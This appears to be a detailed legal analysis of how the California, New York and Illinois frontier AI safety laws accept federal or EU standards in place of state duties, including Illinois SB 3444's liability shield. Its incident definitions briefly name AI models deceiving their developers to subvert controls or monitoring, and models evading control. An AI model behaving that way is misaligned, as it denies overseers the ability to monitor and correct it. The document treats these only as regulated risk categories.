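# Safe-harbour clauses in AI safety law that accept federal agreements or international codes as compliance

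## Frontier AI laws and the clauses that accept outside rules in their place

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. Each law contains a clause that lets a developer meet some of its state duties by following federal rules instead. For example, if a developer in California loses control of a model and someone is injured as a result, the developer must report this to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The developer can meet this duty by reporting only to a federal agency if a federal regulation already requires such reports, the Office has formally accepted that regulation in place of the state rule, and the developer has told the Office it will follow the federal regulation.

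The example is hypothetical for now. The states wrote the three clauses largely for future federal rules, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when the law firm Morrison Foerster compared the clauses in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September 2026.

This kind of provision, a compliance-by-reference clause, treats a party as meeting one law because it meets, or has joined, a standard set by someone else. Other proposals would accept more than federal rules. Some would count a developer's signature on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, drawn up under the EU's AI Act, or its agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Such a clause may only save a company from filing the same report twice, or it may release the company from something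 the state meant to require. To tell which, one has to know what the state laws require.

### Duties and penalties

The three statutes are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California, so the definitions are nearly identical. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Probably only a few companies meet both thresholds, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

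All three laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

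The central duty is for large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) and the risks of models it uses only internally. Each company chooses its own thresholds and is then legally bound by what it wrote.

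A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report is short and covers matters such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators.

Incident reports go to the state, and the public does not see them. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

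- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

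The definition is narrow, so the theft of a model's weights does not fall under the first heading if nobody is hurt. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

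Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. In California, a developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the state's office must agree to the change.

Only Illinois requires an independent audit, while California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties. From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

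California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's Act has no whistleblower section. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Connecticut has enacted similar employee protections with the same thresholds, but not the rest of the California model.

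All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and to pay a share of the state's administrative costs.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
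| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

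The state attorney general enforces these duties in court, and private parties cannot sue for the penalties. California makes one exception, which lets employees who suffer retaliation sue and recover attorney's fees. The penalties are modest, since even the $3 million maximum is 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large. New York's legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum recorded in *California's SB 53*, but negotiations with the governor reduced them. The penalty provisions also cover only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty under these provisions if they fail to do so. The Illinois General Assembly drafted its penalty section the same way.

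Much of what these laws require also appears in rules elsewhere, which makes accepting outside rules plausible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, compared nine state, international and industry texts and found four obligations in all of them: a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework. But the EU also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American state laws leave out, and deadlines for reporting incidents vary. A clause that accepts one set of rules in place of another has to deal with these differences.

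### The parts of a compliance-by-reference clause

Six parts determine how such a clause works.

1. The trigger is what a developer has to do to gain protection. It may have to sign something, such as a code or an agreement with an agency. It may have to elect an outside standard by declaring that it will follow it, or it may have to actually comply with that standard. The three state laws require both a declaration and actual compliance.

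2. The outside standard is the text that stands in for the state's own rule. The enacted laws accept only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, a separate bill with the confusingly similar title of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would accept the EU code or a federal agreement.

3. The judge of equivalence decides whether the outside standard is close enough to the state's rule. The test in the enacted laws is substantial equivalence, and a state agency applies it. Once the agency has formally accepted a federal text, that text is a designated federal standard. A legislature can also make the judgment itself by naming the outside standard in the statute, but then no agency has to look at the match again.

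4. The duties replaced may be a single reporting rule or a whole statute. California and New York confine their clauses to incident reporting, while Illinois would excuse a developer from its whole Act to the extent that the developer meets a sufficiently demanding federal standard.

5. The legal effect is what the developer gains in a dispute. It ranges from a helpful piece of evidence to complete protection from a lawsuit.

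6. The loss of protection covers the ways in which the arrangement ends. The developer may withdraw its declaration or breach the outside standard, or the state may withdraw its acceptance. This part needs most care where signing is the trigger, because a developer that has signed and then broken its promises may still be protected unless the clause provides otherwise.

The owner of an outside standard can amend it after a state accepts it. A state law can adopt the text as it stands on one date (a fixed reference) or follow later amendments (a changing reference). Suppose a state accepts federal guidance with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and the federal agency later extends the deadline to 60 days. Under a fixed reference, the developer must still report within 72 hours to keep its protection. Under a changing reference, it has 60 days, though nobody in the state has voted on the change.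 A fixed reference could also leave a developer following a superseded version for the state and the current one for the federal government, which is the duplication the clause was supposed to remove. The enacted laws deal with part of the problem by requiring the state agency to withdraw or update its acceptance once the federal text no longer meets the test. Senate Bill 3444 refers to the EU requirements without a version or date, so it is unclear which kind of reference its sponsors intended.

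### Legal effects from weakest to strongest

People often call all these clauses safe harbours. A safe harbour is any provision that protects a party from penalties or liability if the party meets stated conditions. The amount of protection varies widely.

1. Evidence of compliance: a court or regulator takes the developer's adherence to the outside standard into account, and may still find a breach.
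2. Rebuttable presumption: the law takes the developer to comply unless the other side proves that it does not.
3. Affirmative defence: the developer defeats the claim if it raises the defence and proves that it met the conditions.
4. Deemed compliance: the law treats the duty as met, whether or not the developer did what the duty literally requires.
5. Immunity from suit: people who suffer harm cannot recover from the developer at all for the harm that the immunity covers.

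The effects are ranked by how much protection they give once they apply. Ranking them by how easy they are to obtain would change the order. A presumption, for instance, can be easier to obtain than an affirmative defence because the other side bears the burden of proof. But the state can overturn a presumption with good evidence of a breach, whereas an affirmative defence ends the claim once it is proved.

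Of the effects listed, deemed compliance and immunity differ the most. Deemed compliance can be quite harmless. The California Legislature also used it for a matter of format, so that a developer that puts its transparency information in a longer document, such as a model's technical report, counts as having published the transparency report. Even when deemed compliance replaces a substantive duty, it settles only whether the developer has met that duty. An injured person can still sue under ordinary liability law, and all three state laws leave existing remedies in place. Senate Bill 3444 combines the two effects. A developer with a suitable agreement would count as meeting the bill's conditions, and would therefore be protected from liability for mass casualties or damage of at least $1 billion, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

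### The difference from pre-emption

Pre-emption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Like a compliance-by-reference clause, it can result in a developer following a federal rule instead of a state one. But a state that uses such a clause decides which federal rules are good enough, can refuse all of them, and can repeal the clause. Under pre-emption, Congress decides instead of the state, and it may displace a state duty without putting an equivalent in its place.

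Several federal proposals would override state AI laws. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while imposing federal framework and audit duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but none of the federal attempts had become a statute by 29 November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

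Senate Bill 3444 would cease to apply if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The effect would be much the same as pre-emption by Congress, but the state would have chosen it in advance.

### Timeline

- August 2025: OpenAI proposes that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they have a safety agreement with a federal agency or have signed the EU Code of Practice.
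- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs California's Senate Bill 53.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act. She signs amendments that bring it closer to California's law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).
- 4 February 2026: Senator Bill Cunningham introduces Senate Bill 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly.
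- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan proposes a federal law that would leave more protective state AI laws standing and displace weaker ones, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

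## How California, New York and Illinois would accept federal rules

California's clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the section on reporting critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois modelled their clauses on it. New York added one duty. Illinois changed more, and a few of its changes have effects the drafters may not have intended.

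### California's clause step by step

Under the Act, California's Office of Emergency Services "may" adopt regulations that designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents, so it can decline to designate even a federal rule that plainly qualifies. It has no deadline for deciding, and the Act gives developers no procedure for requesting a designation.

A federal text qualifies only if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The purpose condition would probably exclude a general federal rule on reporting cyberattacks, even one with a short deadline. The federal text does not have to require any report to California.

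The Act does not define substantial equivalence. To apply the test, the Office would have to compare at least the following:

- the events that a developer must report, which in California are the four kinds of critical safety incident;
- the developers that must report, which in California include those below the $500 million revenue threshold;
- the deadline, and the moment at which it starts to run;
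- the contents of the report, which in California are the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model;
- the separate 24-hour warning of imminent danger.

The word "substantially" leaves room for small differences, so a federal deadline of 16 days might qualify even though California's is 15. A federal rule that is stricter than California's in one respect and weaker in another is harder to judge. For example, it might set a deadline of five days but leave out models that deceive their own developer. The Office could weigh the rule as a whole and accept it, or compare it point by point and refuse. The Act does not specify which method to use.

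Even after a federal text is designated, a developer that wants to use it must declare this to the Office. Without a declaration, the developer continues reporting to the state.

After the declaration, the law deems the developer compliant with the section "to the extent" that it meets the federal text. The phrase most naturally refers to how fully the developer follows the federal text, rather than how fully that text covers the state's rule. On this reading, a developer that followed the five-day rule perfectly would meet the whole California section and would not have to report a deceptive model to anyone. The state could reply that the phrase limits the protection to events the federal rule covers. The Office can avoid this dispute by refusing to designate a rule with such a gap, so it has good reason to compare the federal and state rules point by point. It should also check that the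 federal text requires a 24-hour emergency warning, because California's duty to give one is in the same section as the ordinary report, and a designated federal text would replace both.

California also stops receiving the reports, because the clause doesn't require the developer to send the state copies. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. Incidents that developers report only to a federal agency would be missing from this yearly report unless that agency passed them on.

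A developer that fails to meet the federal text after its declaration violates California's Act. The state can therefore take action even if the federal agency does nothing, although whether a state may enforce a federal standard this way is also a constitutional question.

The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes its regulation. The Office must revoke if the federal text no longer meets the conditions, but revocation may take time. If a federal agency extended a designated deadline from 10 days to 45, a developer that reported on day 40, before the revocation, would have a good argument that it still complied with California law. A developer can leave the arrangement faster than the state can, because the Act sets no notice period for withdrawing a declaration.

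### The duties that remain in California

The legislature limited deemed compliance to "this section", and the only duties that section places on developers are the report within 15 days and the emergency warning within 24 hours. The frontier AI framework, the transparency reports, the ban on misleading statements and the regular summaries of risks from internal use all come from the preceding section, 22757.12. The whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code. A developer that uses a designated federal standard must therefore still meet all those other requirements.

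Compliance with the federal text satisfies one section of California's code, but a breach violates the whole chapter that contains the AI safety rules. California's whistleblower provisions protect covered employees who report a violation of that chapter. A company therefore may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that it missed a designated federal deadline and tells the state attorney general.

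Senate Bill 53 also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which requires no designation or declaration.

### New York's duty to send copies

New York's clause is in subdivisions eight to ten of section 1422 of the General Business Law. It lets an office in the Department of Financial Services designate a federal text by regulation, under the same conditions as in California. The statute requires both equivalent reporting standards and the purpose of addressing catastrophic risk, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* joins the two conditions with "or".

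New York's clause is more specific than California's, which covers a whole section. New York's covers only subdivision three, which contains the 72-hour report and the 24-hour warning. If it covered the whole section, it would also replace the summaries of risks from internal use, which are in subdivision two.

The main addition requires a developer that reports under a designated federal standard to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authority. The state office can then review the incident, alert other agencies and include it in its yearly report. The developer avoids writing a second report, and the state loses little information as long as the federal rule covers the same events.

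New York's office also has broad rulemaking authority and may later add reporting or publication duties, as Morrison Foerster noted. The clause covers only subdivision three, so a declaration would presumably not excuse a developer from new duties outside that subdivision.

### Illinois's wider clause

Under section 17 of the enacted Illinois law, Public Act 104-0538, the state's Emergency Management Agency "shall designate" one or more federal texts, in consultation with the Attorney General. The agency may designate only texts that meet every condition, so the more sensible reading is that the duty applies once a qualifying text exists, although the quoted words alone would oblige the agency to designate something even if no text qualified. Under that reading, the agency would have less freedom to refuse than its counterparts in California and New York, and a developer might challenge a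 refusal in court.

The Illinois agency designates federal rules on its website, where it must also explain how developers declare their intent to comply through them. California and New York must adopt regulations to make the designation, which normally involves public notice and a comment period. A website notice is quicker but may give outsiders less chance to object that a federal text is too weak.

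Illinois also requires more of the federal text than California and New York do. Besides setting reporting standards, the text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act. It must also require large frontier developers to have independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither California nor New York has an audit condition.

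In Illinois, a federal text must meet all the conditions, so a rule that dealt only with incident reporting could not qualify, however strict it was. Illinois offers the widest protection of the three states, but developers are least likely to obtain it there. The audit condition applies from January 2027, a year before the state's own audit duty starts.

The Illinois conditions allow federal rules on reporting and audits to be equivalent to the state's "or stricter", but oddly omit "or stricter" for risk reduction. A federal law that let an agency block the release of dangerous models would be more demanding than the Illinois Act, which leaves each company to set its own thresholds, but it might not count as working in substantially equivalent ways. The audit condition also does not match the state's own audit. A federal audit would have to cover incident reporting, which Illinois does not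 directly ask its own auditors to check, because they check compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency and incident reporting is in another section.

It is unclear how much of the Act a developer would satisfy by following the federal text. The Act would deem a developer compliant "with this Act" to the extent that it met the federal text. But the Act contains whistleblower protections, yearly disclosure statements and fees, and the federal text does not have to contain equivalents. On a literal reading, a developer could follow the federal text and stop providing the anonymous channel through which employees report dangers. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, so that following the federal text would satisfy only the "corresponding requirements" of the Act.

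The literal reading of "this Act" has some support, because the legislators had California's narrower wording in front of them and did not use it. But "this Act" may simply have been the nearest substitute for California's "this section", which would not have worked in Illinois. California's clause is inside the section on incident reporting, so "this section" was enough to identify the duties it replaced. The Illinois clause has a separate section, where the same words would have referred only to the clause itself. The narrower reading also fits the conditions better, since it would be strange to compare reporting, risk reduction and audits so carefully and then excuse a developer from duties that nobody had compared. Even on the literal reading, employees would keep their rights under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which is a separate law.

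Illinois is also less clear about how protection ends. The developer may withdraw its declaration, as in the other states. If a federal text stops meeting the conditions, the agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website, but the Act does not expressly allow it to revoke a designation. The agency could argue that a text it has removed from its list is no longer designated, so protection ends with the update. A developer could answer that the Act mentions only the developer's own withdrawal as a way for protection to end.

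| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Declaration to the Office of Emergency Services, and compliance with the federal text | Declaration to the office in the Department of Financial Services, compliance with the federal text, and copies of federal reports to the state | Declaration through the process on the Emergency Management Agency's website, and compliance with the federal text |
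| Outside standard | Federal law, regulation or guidance on incident reporting that addresses catastrophic risk | Same as California | Federal law, regulation or guidance on incident reporting and risk reduction that also requires independent audits |
| Judge of equivalence | The Office, which may designate by regulation | The office, which may designate by regulation | The agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, which must designate on its website |
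| Duties replaced | 15-day report and 24-hour warning | 72-hour report and 24-hour warning | The whole Act if read literally, or only the duties that correspond to the federal text |
| Legal effect | Deemed compliance with the reporting section; failure violates the chapter | Deemed compliance with subdivision three; failure violates the Act | Deemed compliance with the Act; failure violates the Act |
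| Loss of protection | The developer withdraws, or the Office revokes its regulation | The developer withdraws, or the office revokes its regulation | The developer withdraws; the effect of a website update is unclear |

### A federal rule with a 10-day deadline

Suppose a federal agency requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 10 days of discovering them, and to give a warning within 24 hours in an emergency. The rule uses the states' definitions and is intended to reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not require audits.

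California could designate this rule, because its 10-day deadline is stricter than the state's 15-day one. New York probably could not, because a deadline more than three times as long as the state's 72 hours is hard to call substantially equivalent. Illinois would have the same objection to the deadline and would also have to reject the rule because it doesn't require audits.

Suppose a developer that operates in all three states has made the declaration in California. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been injured. The immediate danger has passed, so no emergency warning is due. The developer must report to New York's office, and to both the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General, by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. Its federal report is due on 11 March. Without the declaration, it would also have to report to California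 by 16 March.

The declaration saves the developer one short report, since California asks for little that the developer has not already told New York and Illinois. In return, the developer has accepted a shorter deadline. If it sends the federal report on 13 March, it has violated California law, although a report to the state that day would have met the ordinary deadline. It could perhaps have avoided this violation by withdrawing its declaration before 11 March and reporting to California by 16 March, but it would still have broken the federal rule.

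Other federal rules would give different results. The table assumes that each rule covers the same incidents and developers as the state laws, contains the emergency warning and is meant to address catastrophic risk.

| Hypothetical federal rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day deadline, no audits | Could qualify | Probably not | No |
| 72-hour deadline, no audits | Could qualify | Could qualify | No |
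| 72-hour deadline, with equivalent risk-reduction and audit duties | Could qualify | Could qualify | Could qualify |
| 30-day deadline, with equivalent risk-reduction and audit duties | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

A federal rule with a 72-hour deadline may still fail if its clock starts later than in New York and Illinois, where it starts when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If the federal clock started only after the developer finished investigating, the report could arrive weeks later. The 30-day rule probably fails in all three states because strict audits cannot make up for slow reporting. A single federal rule could replace the state duties in all three only if it matched the shortest state deadline and met Illinois's conditions on audits and risk reduction.

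### How a developer can violate non-binding guidance

All three laws allow the state to designate a federal guidance document. A company can normally ignore federal guidance without breaking federal law, but a developer that has declared its intent to follow a designated document violates state law if it fails to do so.

Voluntary federal guidance becomes binding under state law when a developer declares that it will follow the guidance to meet a state duty. The three legislatures chose wording that fits this purpose. A qualifying text may "state" standards as well as impose them, and a developer may meet standards as well as comply with requirements. If guidance recommends a report within 72 hours, state law makes that recommendation compulsory only for companies that made the declaration.

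Guidance may be the first federal text that a state has to consider. Federal policy has favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acting as a standards body rather than a regulator, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Vague wording is the most obvious difficulty. Guidance often contains phrases such as "should consider" or "where appropriate", and a court could hardly decide whether a developer had failed to meet such a standard. A state agency can deal with this by designating only guidance with definite deadlines and a definite list of reportable events. Looser guidance should fail the test of substantial equivalence anyway, because the state duties are definite.

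Detection is harder to fix. If no federal agency checks whether developers follow the guidance, the state has to discover failures itself, and California and Illinois would not even receive the reports. New York's copying duty helps, but it applies to incident reports "required by such federal standards". A developer could argue that it owes New York no copies because guidance requires nothing. A court would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of the duty, but the legislature could have prevented it by writing "required or recommended".

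In Illinois, the audit condition may exclude most guidance. A text meets the reporting condition if it "imposes or states" suitable standards, but it meets the audit condition only if it "requires" large developers to undergo audits. Guidance that only recommends an audit does not obviously meet this condition, even though guidance is one of the three kinds of text that the agency may designate.

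### Failures that the penalties may not cover

California treats every failure to meet a designated federal text as a violation, but not every violation carries a penalty. A smaller frontier developer that makes the declaration and then misses the federal deadline violates the Act, but it faces no civil penalty under section 22757.15, which applies only to large frontier developers. The whistleblower protections still cover the violation because they apply to frontier developers of any size.

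Even for a large developer, the penalty section covers only particular failures: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document required by the chapter, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13", and failing to follow its own framework. A breach of the federal text may or may not be one of these failures.

- *No report to anyone.* The penalty should apply. The developer has not met the federal text, so it gets no deemed compliance, and it has not met the state's ordinary deadline either.
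- *A late federal report.* Suppose the developer reports on day 12 under the 10-day rule. The Attorney General can argue that section 22757.13 required a report within 10 days once the developer had made its declaration. The developer can reply that it did report the incident, and that the only deadline written in the section is 15 days.
- *A breach of an additional federal duty.* Suppose the federal rule also obliges developers to preserve computer logs after an incident, and the developer deletes them. It has violated the chapter, but it has not failed to report an incident or to transmit a document. None of the listed failures clearly fits.

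In doubtful cases, the Attorney General could rely on the legislature's instruction that courts construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. That may be enough for the late report. It is less likely to help with the deleted logs, because a court would have to add a new item to the list. A court could not treat a small developer as a large one, however liberally it read the Act.

New York's penalty section has a similar list, and the copying duty fits it well because a copy of a federal report is a document that the New York Act requires the developer to transmit. Illinois has a further problem, because its penalty section covers failures to report "as required by Section 15", but the federal-standard clause is in section 17. If a developer makes the declaration and then reports late to the federal agency, the Illinois Attorney General would probably have to argue that deemed compliance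 had lapsed and that the ordinary 72-hour duty in section 15 applied again. This argument works if the developer sent nothing to the state in time, but not for a purely federal requirement that has no equivalent in section 15.

The legislatures could close most of these gaps by adding one sentence that applies the penalty to any failure to meet a designated federal standard. They would still have to decide whether smaller developers should pay it.

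### No designation so far

As of December 2026, no state appears to have designated a federal standard or begun rulemaking to do so. Morrison Foerster's September comparison of the three laws still described designation as a future step, and no later announcement by any of the three agencies has been found. This is weaker evidence than a statement from the agencies, but it is consistent with the fact that Congress has passed no comprehensive law for the states to accept and two of the three state laws are not yet in force.

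The states have instead been setting up their own reporting channels. California's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal for incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York has also opened a portal, and its Department of Financial Services has set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which administers the RAISE Act, has opened registration for large developers. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

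California has had the power to designate federal rules since January 2026, and New York will have it when its law takes effect. Both states may leave the power unused indefinitely. Illinois's agency will have a duty to designate from January 2027, but the Act sets no date for the first designation. The agency can publish the declaration process immediately, but developers will have no federal option to choose until a federal text meets all the reporting, risk and audit conditions.

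No state could designate the testing agreements that some developers have with CAISI, because an agreement between a company and an agency is not a law, a regulation or a guidance document. But CAISI could publish guidance on incident reporting, which California or New York could designate if it were close enough to the state's own rule.

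## Compliance by signing: OpenAI's 2025 proposal and Illinois Senate Bill 3444

Under the three enacted laws, a developer that declares it will follow a designated federal standard must then follow it. In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering Senate Bill 53, OpenAI proposed that signing the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency be enough for a developer to count as compliant. California did not adopt the idea. In February 2026, Illinois Senate Bill 3444 used the same two triggers but went further by offering developers protection from liability for mass deaths and injuries.

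### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the proposal on 11 August 2025 in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked California to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements" when they either sign a parallel framework such as the Code or enter into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. Lehane did not limit the request to incident reporting or any other duty, and he did not specify what the federal agreement had to contain.

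He gave six reasons:

- The EU Code already contains requirements similar to many that California was considering, so separate state rules would duplicate them or conflict with them.
- Federal and European bodies can carry out reviews that a state cannot, including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise.
- A state that cares about safety should give developers a reason to work with those bodies.
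- Startups cannot bear the compliance costs that large companies can, so California should exempt them and avoid a liability regime that drives them away.
- Chinese companies are unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards slowed down their American competitors.
- Other states tend to follow California, so its approach could become a national model.

A public post that OpenAI (2025) published the next day repeated the request and named CAISI as an example of a suitable agency.

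The argument from expertise is the strongest of the six, but it supports less than Lehane asked for. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the Substack writer nomadsvagabonds agreed that California should not run its own tests on classified biological threats. But the state needs no classified information to make companies publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Those were the main duties in Senate Bill 53, and a federal test of a model fulfils none of them. The argument about startups doesn't support the request either, because a legislature can exempt small companies directly. A California legislative committee moved in that direction at the end of August, raising the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing an audit duty that would have started in 2030.

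The argument about incentives is stronger, because no federal law obliged developers to let CAISI test their models. But OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds without doing anything new. It had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to evaluations with CAISI.

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 seven weeks after the letter. The Act's clause on designated federal texts covers only incident reporting, and no clause accepts the EU Code as compliance. The exception for conflicts with federal contracts does not provide what Lehane wanted, because an agreement that covers similar ground without conflicting with the Act does not excuse the developer from any of the Act's requirements.

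### The liability shield in Senate Bill 3444

In his letter, Lehane asked California to treat regulatory duties as met. Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois, goes further by dealing with what happens in court after a disaster.

Section 10(a), in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if three conditions hold:

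1. The developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol on its website and adhered to the protocol before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one that passes the computing threshold in the enacted laws or has computing costs above $100 million. The bill has no revenue threshold, so the shield would protect small developers too.

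Because the shield applies only above a minimum level of harm, a developer can, strangely, be better protected when its model does more harm. Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures 90 people and damages little property. The victims could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law. If the same weapon killed or seriously injured 110 people, the shield would defeat their claims unless the developer had been at least reckless. In a borderline case, the developer would benefit from proving that the harm was worse than the victims claimed.

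The shield would mainly remove negligence claims. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Recklessness, which is much harder to prove, means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that recklessness is not the usual standard for highly dangerous activities, for which the law typically holds a company liable whatever its state of mind.

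The developer gives little in return. The protocol is a "high-level summary" of seven matters, including the developer's tests, risk thresholds, mitigations and cybersecurity. The developer chooses the thresholds, and for each one it need only give an illustrative summary of actions it "may take". It can redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. It must have followed the protocol before release, but the shield does not depend on whether it does so afterwards, even though the protocol must describe how it will monitor a deployed model. A developer may also skip both documents for a new model if it reasonably foresees no material difference from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

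The bill also imposes almost no duties of its own. A developer that published nothing would lose the shield but would not break the law. In California, by contrast, a large developer that fails to publish a framework faces a civil penalty.

### What the developer has to sign

Section 10(b) offers an alternative to publishing the documents. A developer that has "produced" a safety and security protocol "in a manner substantially similar to this Act" is deemed to have complied with subsection (a) if it does one of two things.

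The first is to agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article under which the EU drew up its Code of Practice. "Agrees to be bound" is stronger than Lehane's "sign onto", and a plaintiff could argue that signing a voluntary code does not bind anyone. The sponsors presumably thought signing would be enough, since the clause would otherwise have little use.

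The second is to enter into an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must have three features:

- It gives the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation.
- It facilitates evaluations of those models, such as assessments of cyber and biological risks.
- It allows the federal government to release information about evaluations of models that are already public.

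These features make the bill more precise than the letter, which would have accepted any "safety-oriented" agreement. But all three concern what the agreement permits. The developer does not have to pass an evaluation, or change a model that does badly in one. The agency does not have to test the particular model that later causes the harm, or disclose any of its findings. A developer that relies on the European Code does not have to prove that it has adhered to it, and the bill sets no consequence if the European Commission finds that it has not.

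The signing route is therefore easier than the ordinary one. A developer that relies on its own documents must publish a protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. If it signs instead, it need only have produced a protocol, and section 10(b) does not require it to publish or follow that protocol.

| Condition | Own documents | EU requirements | Federal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
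| Safety protocol | Published, with the contents listed in section 15 | Produced in a substantially similar manner | Produced in a substantially similar manner |
| Adherence to the protocol | Before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
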